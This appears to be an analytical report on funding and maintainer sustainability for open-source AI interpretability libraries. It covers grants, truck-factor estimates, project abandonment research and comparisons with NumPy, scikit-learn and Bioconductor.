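Infrastructure is also hard to judge. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains about 15 websites and other shared resources for people in AI safety, received $99,330 for a year, but only after a vote. One fund manager strongly supported the grant, while two others who had studied it were unconvinced. Oliver Habryka, another manager, wasn't enthusiastic about any single project in the bundle but had heard of many people who benefited from the group's help. He argued that good infrastructure work often means supporting many people in ways that are hard to document.

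Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards approving a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. This probably favours a bold research idea over a widely used library that no manager is excited about.

### Kinds of funder

| Kind of funder | Example | Size of grant | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Long-Term Future Fund | About $43,000 on average | Median response of 29 days in 2022–23 |
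| Regranting | Manifund | Usually $5,000 to $50,000 | Less than a week from recommendation to payment, if necessary |
| Large foundation | Open Philanthropy | $116,000 to $1.1 million for interpretability at Northeastern | Slower, by Manifund's account |
| AI company programme | OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | No confirmed figure for these tools | — |
| Small donations | Decode's donation page | Any amount | No application |

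The average for the Long-Term Future Fund comes from EA Funds, which reports more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million.

Large foundations mostly support organisations, and a maintainer's request can be too small for them. According to Manifund, Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants on behalf of large donors, rarely considers grants below $200,000. A year of one maintainer's time can cost less than half that amount.

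The difficulty with small donations is that users can get the software for free and leave the cost to somebody else. In a comment on Manifund, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote that more than 500 public repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and well-known AI safety groups. A payment of $180 a year for each of 500 repositories would give the library $90,000 a year. The comment prompted one donation, from Austin Chen, who works at Manifund and was also Neuronpedia's first donor.

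### How regranting works

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, who chooses the grants. Regranting is fast because one person can decide alone. Manifund collects the money, asks donors to contribute 5% towards its own costs, and gives each regrantor a budget, typically of $100,000 or more. Most regrantors are AI safety experts with other jobs. They can't withdraw the money for themselves. They publish their reasons for each grant, and Manifund handles the payment.

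Regrantors can also look for projects instead of waiting for applications. Both libraries that received money this way in 2025 did so because Neel Nanda had asked their maintainers to apply. Nanda had often heard people complain that adding models to TransformerLens was hard, which was the problem Meyer wanted to solve. A committee without an interpretability researcher would have had to learn about the problem by asking others.

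Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million from April 2025 to June 2026. Three went to TransformerLens and one to SAELens, the last of these four in August 2025. Together they totaled about $25,000, or just over 1% of the money.

Nanda gave about four-fifths of that $25,000. Manifund also lists a $55,000 donation from Nanda to a single four-to-six-month project to improve SAEs. That is nearly three times what Nanda gave the two libraries combined, though the libraries had asked for little. Nanda paid the SAELens request in full and gave TransformerLens exactly what Meyer needed for two months.

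### Known grants

The table includes grants to developers of the tools for their research, since some of the software came out of that research.

| Date | Recipient and purpose | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | David Bau's group at Northeastern, two years of research | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 |
| February 2023 | Joseph Bloom, six months of research | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 |
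| July 2023 | Joseph Bloom, research | Manifund regranting | $25,000 |
| July 2023 | Neuronpedia, work already done | Austin Chen, through Manifund | $2,500 |
| 2023 | Neuronpedia | Effective Ventures | $25,000 |
| September 2023 | Samuel Marks, a research post in Bau's group | Open Philanthropy | $116,072 |
| 2024 | Neuronpedia, one year | Long-Term Future Fund | — |
| April 2024 | TransformerLens, one year of maintenance | Long-Term Future Fund | $90,000 |
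| 2024 | Bau's group, two years of research | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 |
| July–August 2025 | TransformerLens, bridge funding | Neel Nanda, Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen, through Manifund | About $18,000 |
| August 2025 | SAELens and other Decode projects | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $6,800 |

Funders' records confirm most of these figures. The $90,000 is less certain, because the Long-Term Future Fund's report for that period stops at the end of March 2024. The $25,000 figure for Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, comes from a comment by Lin on Manifund. That money was probably the three-month grant that Lin described in an early Neuronpedia post as about to run out.

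TransformerLens's bridge funding (a short grant that covers the gap between two longer ones) had a goal of $30,000, but regrantors gave about $18,000. Meyer may have found the rest elsewhere, since the project later had enough money for full-time development until the end of 2025, according to an update.

Neuronpedia has also received money from three sources that the table omits because their dates and amounts are unconfirmed. Manifund names them as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants; AISTOF, a pooled fund for AI safety; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder that also supports AI safety work. The table also omits Decode's request for money to make feature dashboards, in Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, because no payment has been confirmed. Nanda expected to pay at least part of it, but Nanda's list of donations has no entry under that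 name.

The list is surely incomplete. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 Long-Term Future Fund grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

Open Philanthropy's three grants to Northeastern total nearly $1.8 million, far more than all the confirmed grants to TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia combined. It gave the money for research and didn't mention software. *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) describes the smallest grant as supporting research by Marks, who also helped write dictionary_learning. The foundation may therefore have paid for part of that library without intending to, and it had no particular reason to pay for its upkeep.

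Other grants combine tools with research or teaching. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a six-month stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund to Sviatoslav Chalnev for interpretability research and open-source tooling. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* records $737,000 over two years for research, open-source course materials and a mentorship programme. Grants that pay only for maintaining a library, like the one from April 2024, are unusual.

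### What a maintainer's stipend is worth

The $90,000 works out at $7,500 a month before tax. The Long-Term Future Fund often aimed to pay about 70% of what a person would earn in industry for similar work. Under that rule,

$90,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $128,600

so this would have been the standard offer to an engineer who could earn about $129,000 elsewhere. The fund may have reached the figure in some other way, and Meyer started the job part time.

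Chen's estimate for the first version of Neuronpedia, $10,000 to $20,000 for three to four weeks of work, is equivalent to about $130,000 to $347,000 a year. Contractors charge more than employees earn, partly because they have weeks without work, so an engineer's salary would probably be near the lower end of this range or below it. The gap is much wider for the strongest machine-learning researchers. Bergal and colleagues believed that some of their grantees could earn over $400,000 a year at AI companies.

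A stipend is also worth less than a salary of the same size. The Long-Term Future Fund provided no health insurance or office, and Habryka estimated that self-employed people need 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, a $90,000 stipend is equivalent to a salary of about $64,000 to $75,000.

The bridge funding paid less. Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months, or $5,000 a month, a third less than the earlier rate. Fabian Degen's share was $1,500 a month.

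NDIF's federal award is worth 25 times as much per year as the TransformerLens stipend, but it also has to cover a computing service and a training programme. A $90,000 stipend pays for one person's time and leaves nothing for a second engineer to answer users when the first is ill or on holiday.

### The case for short grants

Quick funding matters most when a project is new or a maintainer's money is about to run out. A regrantor can pay a maintainer for two months while a slower funder considers a larger request.

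Short grants also let donors and recipients stop or change course easily. Neuronpedia was still a game when Chen gave it $2,500, and Bloom's $50,000 was for studying a model trained by reinforcement learning, not for the work on SAEs that led to SAELens. Neither Lin nor Bloom could have described their eventual product in an application for a four-year award.

Donors can also fund people without a track record, because they lose little money if they choose badly and can see what a person does in six months before offering more. A maintainer who wants to leave can finish the grant and go without breaking a long contract.

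### The case against them

Grants and donations can leave gaps in funding. Lin had to pay Neuronpedia's bills personally in February 2024. TransformerLens may have had a gap as well. If its one-year grant started in April 2024, it ended around March 2025, and the first bridge grant on record is from July. Meyer had built a working prototype of TransformerBridge by then, so some of that work may have been unpaid.

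Applying repeatedly for grants also takes time away from work on the software. Half of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, so someone on a two-month grant would have to apply for the next one by about halfway through, before they had much to show. Established maintainers probably had better odds than the average applicant, but they still had to write the application and prepare for a refusal.

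Large maintenance projects can take longer than the funding period. Meyer used the two-month grant to produce a test version of TransformerLens 3, as planned. The final version came out in April 2026, nearly four months after the end of Meyer's reported full-time funding. Larson had taken over by then, though there is no good evidence that funding was the reason.

The 2025 grants depended heavily on one donor's interest. Nanda prompted both applications and supplied most of the regranting money. In late 2026, Nanda had about $69,000 left to give, not enough for another year of TransformerLens maintenance at the 2024 rate.

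Short grants therefore work much better for starting a library than for keeping it going. Manifund similarly advises regrantors to make small, urgent grants, and considers larger, slower funders a better fit for an organisation's yearly planning.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund stepped down and closed it. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons. Few other funders made AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017, but several organisations now make many. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable.

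Legal difficulties also contributed. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and making some of its grants legally safe took a lot of time. Grants to individuals, which maintainers' stipends often are, were among the difficult kinds.

The managers decided not to hand the fund to a new team because they thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that new managers should earn their own reputation.

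About $3.7 million remained. The managers planned to distribute three-quarters of it themselves, partly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and accepts applications at any time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and will rarely exceed $300,000. The fund supports early-stage work by individuals, new organisations, or existing organisations starting something new.

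Longview is closing another pooled fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, around the same time, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, decided it could not extend its favourable view of the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund, because the scope and team are different. This may make it harder for the new fund to attract small donors at first.

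### What is left for mature tools

The cost of maintaining TransformerLens for a year falls within the new fund's usual grant range, but at four years old, the library is too old to count as an early-stage project. EA Funds prefers to leave established organisations to institutional funders, which it believes already serve them well. This reasonably describes NDIF's situation, but TransformerLens is too small for institutional funders.

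A maintainer can present some of the work as a new project. In 2025, Meyer asked for money mostly to build TransformerBridge, and mentioned general support for the library only as a use for additional money. But answering issues, publishing releases and keeping up with changes in Hugging Face's code are not new projects. If donors pay only for new things, maintainers have a reason to add features or rewrite working code, which creates more upkeep.

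Lightcone Commons may be a better place to apply. Evaluators rank the proposals, and each funder chooses which evaluators to trust and how much. Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Individuals can apply, and rounds should take place about every three months. The first was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. A proposal to maintain a library would still have to compete with every other AI safety proposal.

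That competition may be difficult because donors look for rare, very large successes. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to justify all the rest. Manifund's favourite example is the $143,000 it gave in 2023 to Timaeus, a research group that later became part of an organisation with a $160 million grant. Maintenance, by contrast, is very likely to be useful but very unlikely to grow a thousandfold. Manifund lists Neuronpedia and Bloom among its greatest successes, but for grants that helped them get started rather than for maintenance.

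Some donors pay for upkeep in advance. QURI, which makes software for estimating uncertain quantities, no longer has full-time employees but has enough money for at least four years of servers, software maintenance and bookkeeping. Its main applications are cheap and fairly simple to run. An interpretability library needs more work because the models it supports keep changing. Four years at $90,000 a year would cost $360,000, more than the Transformative AI Fund normally gives.

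No 2026 funding call appears to be specifically for maintaining interpretability software. The Transformative AI Fund's page mentions infrastructure, but its example is "field-building", which usually means recruiting, training and connecting people. A maintainer could apply under that heading but wouldn't know whether the fund's managers think it includes code.

The evidence that AI safety donors will pay for shared software is better in the neighbouring field of AI testing. In October 2025, three Manifund regrantors together gave $50,000 to Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, had recently given about $20,000 for three months of full-time contributions to Inspect, the software that runs the tests. In those few months, Inspect and its tests received nearly three times as much from regrantors as TransformerLens and SAELens did in the whole funding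 cycle.

### Donations from AI company staff

Many funders expect large sums of new money from people who became rich working at AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the amount people intend to give away. The $90,000 for TransformerLens is about 1/400,000 of the lower figure.

Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They have good judgement but, until recently, had little money to give. For 2026, Manifund is asking such people to pay for part of their own budgets, while it handles the payments. It has already tried this with a programme of very small grants run by Leo Gao.

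So far there is little public evidence that this wealth has reached interpretability tools. Nanda works at Google DeepMind, but the grants to TransformerLens and SAELens came from a budget funded mostly by Manifund. That budget also received two direct donations, of $18,500 and $10,500, in the summer of 2026. Nanda gave $20,400 to interpretability research at about the same time. Manifund's public list doesn't identify the two donors or their employers.

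More money would not necessarily help maintainers. EA Funds argues that the main shortage will be of organisations that can hire people and spend the money well, and it wants to create more of them. TransformerLens has two maintainers and could not sensibly spend millions. A very wealthy donor may find it easier to start a new institute than to notice that an existing library needs $90,000.

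## What happens when a project depends on one person

Even a well-funded project can't quickly replace a maintainer who knows the code. If Larson and Meyer both left TransformerLens, a donor could pay a new engineer within a week, but the engineer might need months to learn how the library works. Software engineers measure this risk with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before most of a project's code had no one who knew it well.

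People worried about projects depending on one person before the term "truck factor" existed. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) describe how an employee of a US standards agency posted imaginary news of Guido van Rossum's death to the Python mailing list in 1994. Van Rossum had created the language, and the employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on him.

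### How to calculate it

The method of Avelino and colleagues needs only the history of changes that a repository already stores.

1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation, images and code copied from other projects.
2. Merge duplicate identities. Two accounts count as one developer if they share an email address or if their names differ by at most one character.
3. Go through each file's history, including any change of name, and record who created the file and who changed it.
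4. Score each developer's knowledge of each file, and use the scores to decide who the file's authors are.
5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, and check how many files still have an author. Repeat until fewer than half do. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

The score in step 4 is called the degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

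FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Because of the logarithm, each change by someone else reduces the score by less than the one before. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

Avelino and colleagues then divide each score by the highest score for the same file. A developer counts as an author if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293. They chose these thresholds after inspecting 120 files from six popular projects. When they ranked the people who had edited each file by the number of lines each was the last to edit, 91% of the authors were in the top three.

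The formula gives creating a file as much weight as nearly seven later changes. A developer who creates a file and never touches it again still counts as an author until a colleague has changed it ten times, even if that takes years.

### A small example

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have written a library with five files. Ana created `hooks.py` and later changed it twice, while Ben has changed it twelve times. Their scores for this file are:

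Ana: 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 2 − 0.321 × ln 13 ≈ 3.90

Ben: 3.293 + 0 + 0.164 × 12 − 0.321 × ln 3 ≈ 4.91

Ben has the highest score, and Ana's is 3.90 ÷ 4.91 ≈ 0.79 of it, so both are authors. Ana also created `loader.py` and has changed it ten times, against Ben's four. There Ana scores 5.51 and Ben only 3.18, which is too low on both tests. Suppose the same calculation for the other files gives these results:

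| File | Authors |
|---|---|
| `hooks.py` | Ana, Ben |
| `loader.py` | Ana |
| `cache.py` | Ana |
| `plots.py` | Ben |
| `gemma.py` | Chloe |

The process first removes Ana, who is an author of the most files (three). Three of the five files (60%) still have an author. Removing Ben next leaves only `gemma.py` (20%) with an author, so the process stops with a truck factor of 2.

If Ben had changed `hooks.py` only twice, his score would have been 3.27, just below the minimum for authorship. Ana's departure alone would then have left three files without an author, and the truck factor would have been 1. A third change would have made Ben an author and brought the truck factor back to 2, so a single edit can double the truck factor of a very small project.

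### Results on popular projects

Avelino and colleagues ran the method on 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of them and 2 for another 31%, and three-quarters scored 4 or less. Linux had the highest score, 57. Low scores are therefore normal even for well-known software, and a library written by two people can hardly score above 2.

A project's truck factor depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, has thousands of short "formulas", each with instructions for installing one package. Its truck factor was 250 with the formulas and 2 without them. TransformerLens has a somewhat similar structure, with a shared core and an adapter for each architecture. If a different volunteer wrote each adapter, the library could have a high truck factor even if only two people understood the core.

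Reorganising code can also distort the method's results. Git, the system that records the changes, can track a renamed file, but when a file is split, the new files can lose their link to its history. Meyer split TransformerLens's file of nearly 3,000 lines into one file per class, so the method probably counts Meyer as the "creator" of a lot of code that Nanda and others wrote.

Avelino and colleagues checked their estimates by asking the projects' developers, and got usable answers from 62 projects. Developers of 49 fully or partly agreed with the list of main developers. Only 30 projects' developers fully or partly agreed that losing those people would cause trouble, while those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they expected somebody else to take over. The method is therefore better at identifying who knows the code than at predicting what happens when they leave. *Knowledge Islands* (2024)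 uses a later version that replaces the authorship score with a measure of expertise that an earlier study had found more accurate.

### Concentration in four interpretability tools

Calculating a proper truck factor for TransformerLens, SAELens, nnsight or Neuronpedia would require the full history of every file. The public records below indicate only roughly how much each project depends on a few people.

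| Project | Date of record | Sign of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | October 2024 to February 2025 | Two people opened 56 of 77 pull requests |
| SAELens | 2026 | Chanin leads development; the package is on Chanin's PyPI account |
| nnsight | January 2026 | Release notes credit the NDIF team and one other contributor |
| Neuronpedia | April 2026 | The code is on Lin's personal account |

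The TransformerLens record is the most detailed. According to Ecosyste.ms, seventeen people opened pull requests in those four months, but eleven of them opened only one. Applying the removal rule to pull requests instead of files gives a score of 2. Removing Meyer's pull requests leaves 57% of the total, and removing Degen's as well leaves 27%. But pull requests vary greatly in size. Nine of Degen's removed `einsum` from different parts of the code, and together they may have taken less work than adding one new model.

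The same record shows how much contributors depended on Meyer's approval. Only 2 of Meyer's 33 requests were still open at the end of the period, compared with 7 of the 21 from the fifteen occasional contributors. Some of the seven were recent or unfinished, so Meyer may not have caused every delay. Having many contributors gives a project little protection if they all need the same person to approve their work. In September 2024, Snyk, a company that checks software packages for security problems, counted 90 contributors to TransformerLens but only one maintainer of the package.

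There is less evidence about the other three projects. SAELens is one of 11 packages on Chanin's PyPI account, so Chanin has other software to maintain. Ecosyste.ms lists an earlier address for nnsight under Fiotto-Kaufman's personal account, which suggests that it began as largely one person's project. It now has three paid engineers, but the release notes credit them as a team and don't show whether all three know the core. The clearest sign that Neuronpedia depends on one person is that new data reaches the public site only through Lin.

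A project can also lose more than knowledge of its code. Neuronpedia would go down if the only person with access to its servers left, even if ten others knew every file. NDIF's engineers can cover for one another but depend largely on the same grant. Someone who understands every line of SAELens may still lack the judgement to notice when its features are misleading. A developer surveyed by Avelino and colleagues thought the real danger was losing institutional memory, which no program could measure unless all of a project's communication was public.

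### When all the key developers leave

The best evidence on what happens next is from *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou et al., 2019), which calculated truck factors year by year for 1,932 popular GitHub projects. The study counted a developer as gone if their last change was at least a year older than the project's latest one. By this rule, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their key developers at least once.

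Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one new person became a key developer. In 86% of the recoveries there was exactly one such person, so most of the recovered projects probably still depended on a single developer. 64% of the recoveries happened within a year and another 23% in the second year. The new developers had already contributed to the project in 52% of the recoveries, were complete newcomers in 41%, and were a mix of the two in the rest.

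Projects that didn't recover after their key developers left rarely stopped immediately. Half of them had at least 126 more changes, all from minor contributors. An outsider who saw a few changes every month might think such a project was healthy.

The 16% figure is probably too low, because Avelino and colleagues left out projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained. But the one-year rule also wrongly counts some developers as gone. In a test on past activity, 18% of key developers had at some point gone more than a year without making a change and then come back. The rule can also miss real handovers, because any change counts as activity. Nanda was still making small fixes to TransformerLens in 2024, so Nanda would have counted as active for months after Meyer took over.

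Research from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on the difference between a paused project and one that has ended. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of scientific software that goes dormant and revives, notes that one earlier study defined abandonment as a year without changes and another as two years. baukit had gone about eleven months without a change when ecosyste.ms last checked it, so it did not yet meet either definition. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) reports that scientific projects last longer than one might expect. That is encouraging for interpretability tools, although, unlike most scientific software, they have to keep up with new language models every month.

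*MALTA* (2026), a paper on abandoned packages, describes a low truck factor as a significant predictor of abandonment. It also reports on Abandabot-Predict, a program that uses a language model to predict whether the abandonment of a particular dependency would affect developers. In a test with 124 maintainers, the program scored 0.68 out of 1 without information about how they used the dependency, and 0.84 with it. Abandonment can affect some users much more than others. If TransformerLens were abandoned, a student who had finished a paper on GPT-2 might never notice, while a group planning to study the next Gemma model would need a replacement.

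An abandoned package also affects people who have never heard of it. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) maps the dependencies between PyPI packages to compare ways of choosing whom to support. It uses the member lists of GitHub organisations to count the maintainers each choice would reach. Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens, has no public members, so a donor who used only public lists would not find anyone who maintains the package.

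### What users lose

Fixes usually slow down first. A developer who took over the Java library dropwizard/metrics told Avelino and colleagues that some problems had gone unresolved for a long time after the main author left. Users can repair their own copies in the meantime, but every laboratory has to find and fix the same fault separately.

An interpretability library that gets no adapters for new models gradually becomes a tool for studying old ones, whereas a file-compression library can go a year without changes and still do its job. Each TransformerLens 3 adapter serves a whole model family, so the library could keep up with new members of existing families for a while, provided that Hugging Face didn't change the underlying code.

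Old results can become hard to reproduce even if nobody wants to use the library for anything new. Someone can rebuild the original setup only if the researcher recorded the version of every package and a computer that can run those versions is still available. Lucid's free notebooks stopped working when Google removed the old version of TensorFlow from its notebook service.

Lost credentials can keep a willing successor from helping. Anyone may copy TransformerLens's code and repair it, but people who type `pip install transformer_lens` will keep getting the last version published by someone with access to the original package. PyPI has a procedure for transferring an abandoned name, but the successor must first try to reach the owner and must explain why a new name wouldn't be enough. For the 2019 study, Avelino and colleagues also surveyed people who had revived projects. Of the 27 who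 answered the question about barriers, 5 mentioned difficulty getting access to the main repository. nnsight's automated releases avoid part of this problem.

### A hostile successor

When a lone maintainer hands over control, the successor may be an attacker. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone, as an unpaid hobby. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Tan gradually gained the authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases containing a backdoor, hidden code that could have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March while investigating why logins had become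 about half a second slower. Most systems had not yet installed the affected versions.

Before the attack, Tan looked like an ideal successor, with years of useful contributions and plenty of time for a project that needed help. Someone who judged the project only by its truck factor would have welcomed a second active developer.

Interpretability libraries have far fewer users than xz, but some of those users would interest an attacker because their machines may hold unpublished research or model weights. TransformerLens also needs a Hugging Face access token to load restricted models such as Llama, and malicious code could steal that token. Choosing successors through personal contacts helps keep an attacker from taking over a project. Meyer already knew Larson from a previous job, whereas Collin knew Tan only online.

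### Remedies

The 2019 data suggest that adding a second maintainer helps less than one might hope. Two-thirds of the departures happened in projects with a truck factor of 1, which made up 55% of the sample. These figures imply that roughly a fifth of the projects with one key developer lost that person, while about an eighth of the others lost all of theirs. If two developers each had a one-in-five chance of leaving, independently of each other, both would leave in only one project in 25. Key developers therefore seem to leave for shared reasons, though the calculation is rough and the two groups of projects differ in other ways.

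A second maintainer protects a project much better against one person's illness or new job than against the end of a grant that pays both people. The Point Cloud Library, software for processing 3D scans, may be an example of the second problem. It had six key developers, all of whom had left by mid-2015. A non-profit organisation had supported the project, but its website and social media accounts stopped getting updates in 2014.

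Developers and the people who take over their projects disagree about the value of documentation. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers in 2015 what would soften the loss of a key developer, 36 answers mentioned documentation, more than twice as many as mentioned anything else. These answers were mostly opinions about a loss that hadn't happened. In their 2019 study, 29 people described what had helped them revive a project. Twelve mentioned friendly and active owners or members, and documentation wasn't among the reported answers. One person wrote that the existing maintainer's responsiveness was "the key factor".

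The best-supported arrangement is therefore probably a handover in which the old maintainer stays for a few months to answer questions, as Meyer did for Larson. Notes are still worth writing, because a maintainer who leaves suddenly can't answer questions. The main author of homebrew-cask, an add-on for Homebrew, left without causing trouble, which one of its developers credited to both comprehensive documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers.

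There is less evidence for shared credentials. Only four answers in the 2015 survey mentioned shared permissions, but the five successors who had trouble getting access show why they matter. The xz case shows the risk of sharing them too freely. One compromise is to let two trusted people publish releases and require each to approve the other's changes. That would have made Tan's attack harder, but the second person has to review the changes carefully, and a volunteer may not have time. Automated publishing is also vulnerable, because anyone who can alter the release job may be able to publish a malicious version.

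None of these studies measured whether moving a repository to an organisation account helps a project survive. The case for moving is mainly practical, since it takes almost no effort, GitHub redirects old links, and a second owner can add a new maintainer if the first disappears. An organisation with only one owner is no safer than a personal account. TransformerLens, SAELens and nnsight have all moved from personal accounts to organisations.

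Neuronpedia would gain the most from such a move because its code is still on Lin's account. Moving the code wouldn't give anyone else access to the domain name, database or cloud accounts, so Decode would have to arrange access to each of those separately.

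## How other scientific software is sustained

Some scientific libraries that predate large language models have outlasted their first maintainers, grants and host institutions. NumPy, scikit-learn, Bioconductor and Theano all began with volunteers or a small research group. A charity now holds NumPy's money, scikit-learn has moved from a research institute to a company, and Bioconductor has been funded mainly by one public grant. A university laboratory developed Theano for about ten years and then stopped.

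### NumPy: eleven years without a grant

Most scientific programs in Python use NumPy for arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Travis Oliphant started the project in 2006, and it received its first grant about eleven years later. The Moore Foundation gave $645,020 over two years, according to NumFOCUS's *NumPy receives first ever funding thanks to Moore Foundation*. In December 2017 the Sloan Foundation added $659,359. Nathaniel Smith, the developer who led the work, wrote in *Another grant update, & numpy job ad is up!* (2017) that the two grants had begun as a single proposal.

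The money went to the University of California, Berkeley, which could employ people. Smith's message also announced the first job advert, which had taken some time to get through the university's administration. The first two full-time developers, Matti Picus and Tyler Reddy, started in 2018. The Sloan Foundation's grant record describes a high barrier for new contributors and a large "technical debt", meaning old shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder.

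A later grant went through NumFOCUS, NumPy's fiscal sponsor. In 2019 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, gave $195,000 for NumPy and OpenBLAS, a library for fast matrix arithmetic. Quansight Labs, a group of open-source developers within the consulting company Quansight, published the spending plan. NumFOCUS would use $55,000 for OpenBLAS, mostly to hire one of the library's developers as a contractor. The other $140,000 would go to Quansight for a NumPy maintainer's time, a technical writer and a web designer.

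NumPy's paid team is still small. Infra Finder, a directory of research infrastructure, lists the project with one to five full-time staff and six to ten volunteers.

### What a fiscal sponsor does and takes

NumFOCUS is a US charity that supports scientific software. Its first sponsored project was IPython, a tool for running Python interactively, and NumFOCUS's *History* records a large Microsoft donation for IPython in 2013. According to NumFOCUS's *Project Support*, a sponsored project formally becomes part of the charity, which handles its finances and provides operational and legal support. NumFOCUS also awards small development grants. It can be the official applicant for grants to sponsored projects, and sometimes does this for projects it doesn't sponsor.

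Most sponsors keep part of the money. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts* lists 5% to 10% as the most common fee, though some sponsors take 15% or more of government grants because these require stricter audits. Open Source Collective, which hosts more than 3,000 projects, charges 10%, according to Simply Secure's *Fiscal sponsorship*. NumFOCUS took an unspecified share of the 2019 grant. At 10%, a sponsor would keep $9,000 of a grant the size of the one TransformerLens received in 2024.

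A sponsor can itself depend heavily on one donor. Grantable's *NumFOCUS INC*, a summary of US tax filings, counts $13.5 million in grants to NumFOCUS from 2019 to 2024, including $11.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. CZI has made many of its software grants through a fund at that foundation, so much of the $11.5 million was probably CZI's money.

### Scikit-learn: an institute, a consortium and a company

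Scikit-learn is a Python library of standard machine-learning methods. David Cournapeau wrote the first version in 2007 as a student summer project funded by Google. After a dormant period, four developers relaunched it with backing from Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and published the first release in February 2010.

*Public-private funding models in open source software development* (Osborne, 2024) draws on 25 interviews with maintainers, sponsors and officials. It reports an estimate of €1.5 million for Inria's support of scikit-learn over 13 years. This is about €115,000 a year, not much more than the 2024 stipend for one TransformerLens maintainer. The estimate may be low, since scikit-learn's *Institutional support* puts the contributions of Inria and its successor at several million euros or dollars. Other institutions paid for many shorter posts. Télécom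 ParisTech, a French engineering school, paid five people at various times between 2014 and 2017. Columbia University paid Andreas Müller from 2016 to 2020, and Microsoft then paid him until 2026.

In 2018 scikit-learn's developers set up a consortium at Inria's foundation because academic funding "was not reliable enough", according to slides from the scikit-learn consortium (2019). Companies paid €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year, depending on how involved they wanted to be in its committees. The community wrote a roadmap, the companies wrote a wish list, and the core developers commented on it before a committee met to agree on the work, so companies could not simply order features.

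A much larger offer came in November 2021, when the French government announced €32 million for scikit-learn and related tools. Officials wanted the library to expand into deep learning, to give France an alternative to PyTorch and TensorFlow. Osborne found that the maintainers resisted and insisted that enough of the money go to maintenance. François Goupil, the community manager, welcomed the requirement to find matching funds elsewhere in Europe, because he considered it "dangerous" to depend entirely on either the state or private companies.

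The government also wanted a plan for the library to support itself, with private investment. Gaël Varoquaux, one of the founders, admits in *Promoting open source from Inria to Probabl* that he is not good at this kind of work. The plan led to Probabl, a company Inria spun off in 2023, and the Inria team moved there the following February. Outside investors, founders and employees, and public institutions each have a block of votes, so no group can easily redirect the company alone.

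Probabl had raised €18.5 million by October 2025, according to Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan's AI raises €13m seed* (2025). Its first paid product was still in testing, so the company relied largely on investment. Probabl now employs ten scikit-learn contributors besides Varoquaux, who works there part time. Nvidia employs another core maintainer full time, and CZI and the British foundation Wellcome support four more people's work. NumFOCUS still handles donations.

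Scikit-learn could therefore lose any one of these funders and still keep some paid developers. But not all the libraries it depends on have this protection. Julien Jerphanion, a scikit-learn maintainer, told Osborne that only two people maintained OpenBLAS.

### Bioconductor: a core team on one long grant

Bioconductor is a collection of programs for analysing genetic data, written in the statistical language R. Robert Gentleman and others started it in autumn 2001. It had 1,383 packages when it published its 2017 annual report and 2,418 by April 2026.

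Bioconductor has too many packages for a small team to maintain, so their authors, mostly scientists elsewhere, remain responsible for them. A core team maintains the shared parts and runs the machines that build and test everything. If a package keeps failing and its author doesn't repair it, Bioconductor eventually removes it.

The main grant for Bioconductor's core team comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). With renewals, it ran from September 2006 to 28 February 2026, according to AI Analytics' *Bioconductor*, a copy of the federal record. It was recently worth about $1.3 million a year, or less than $600 per package, and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute shared the money with several other institutions.

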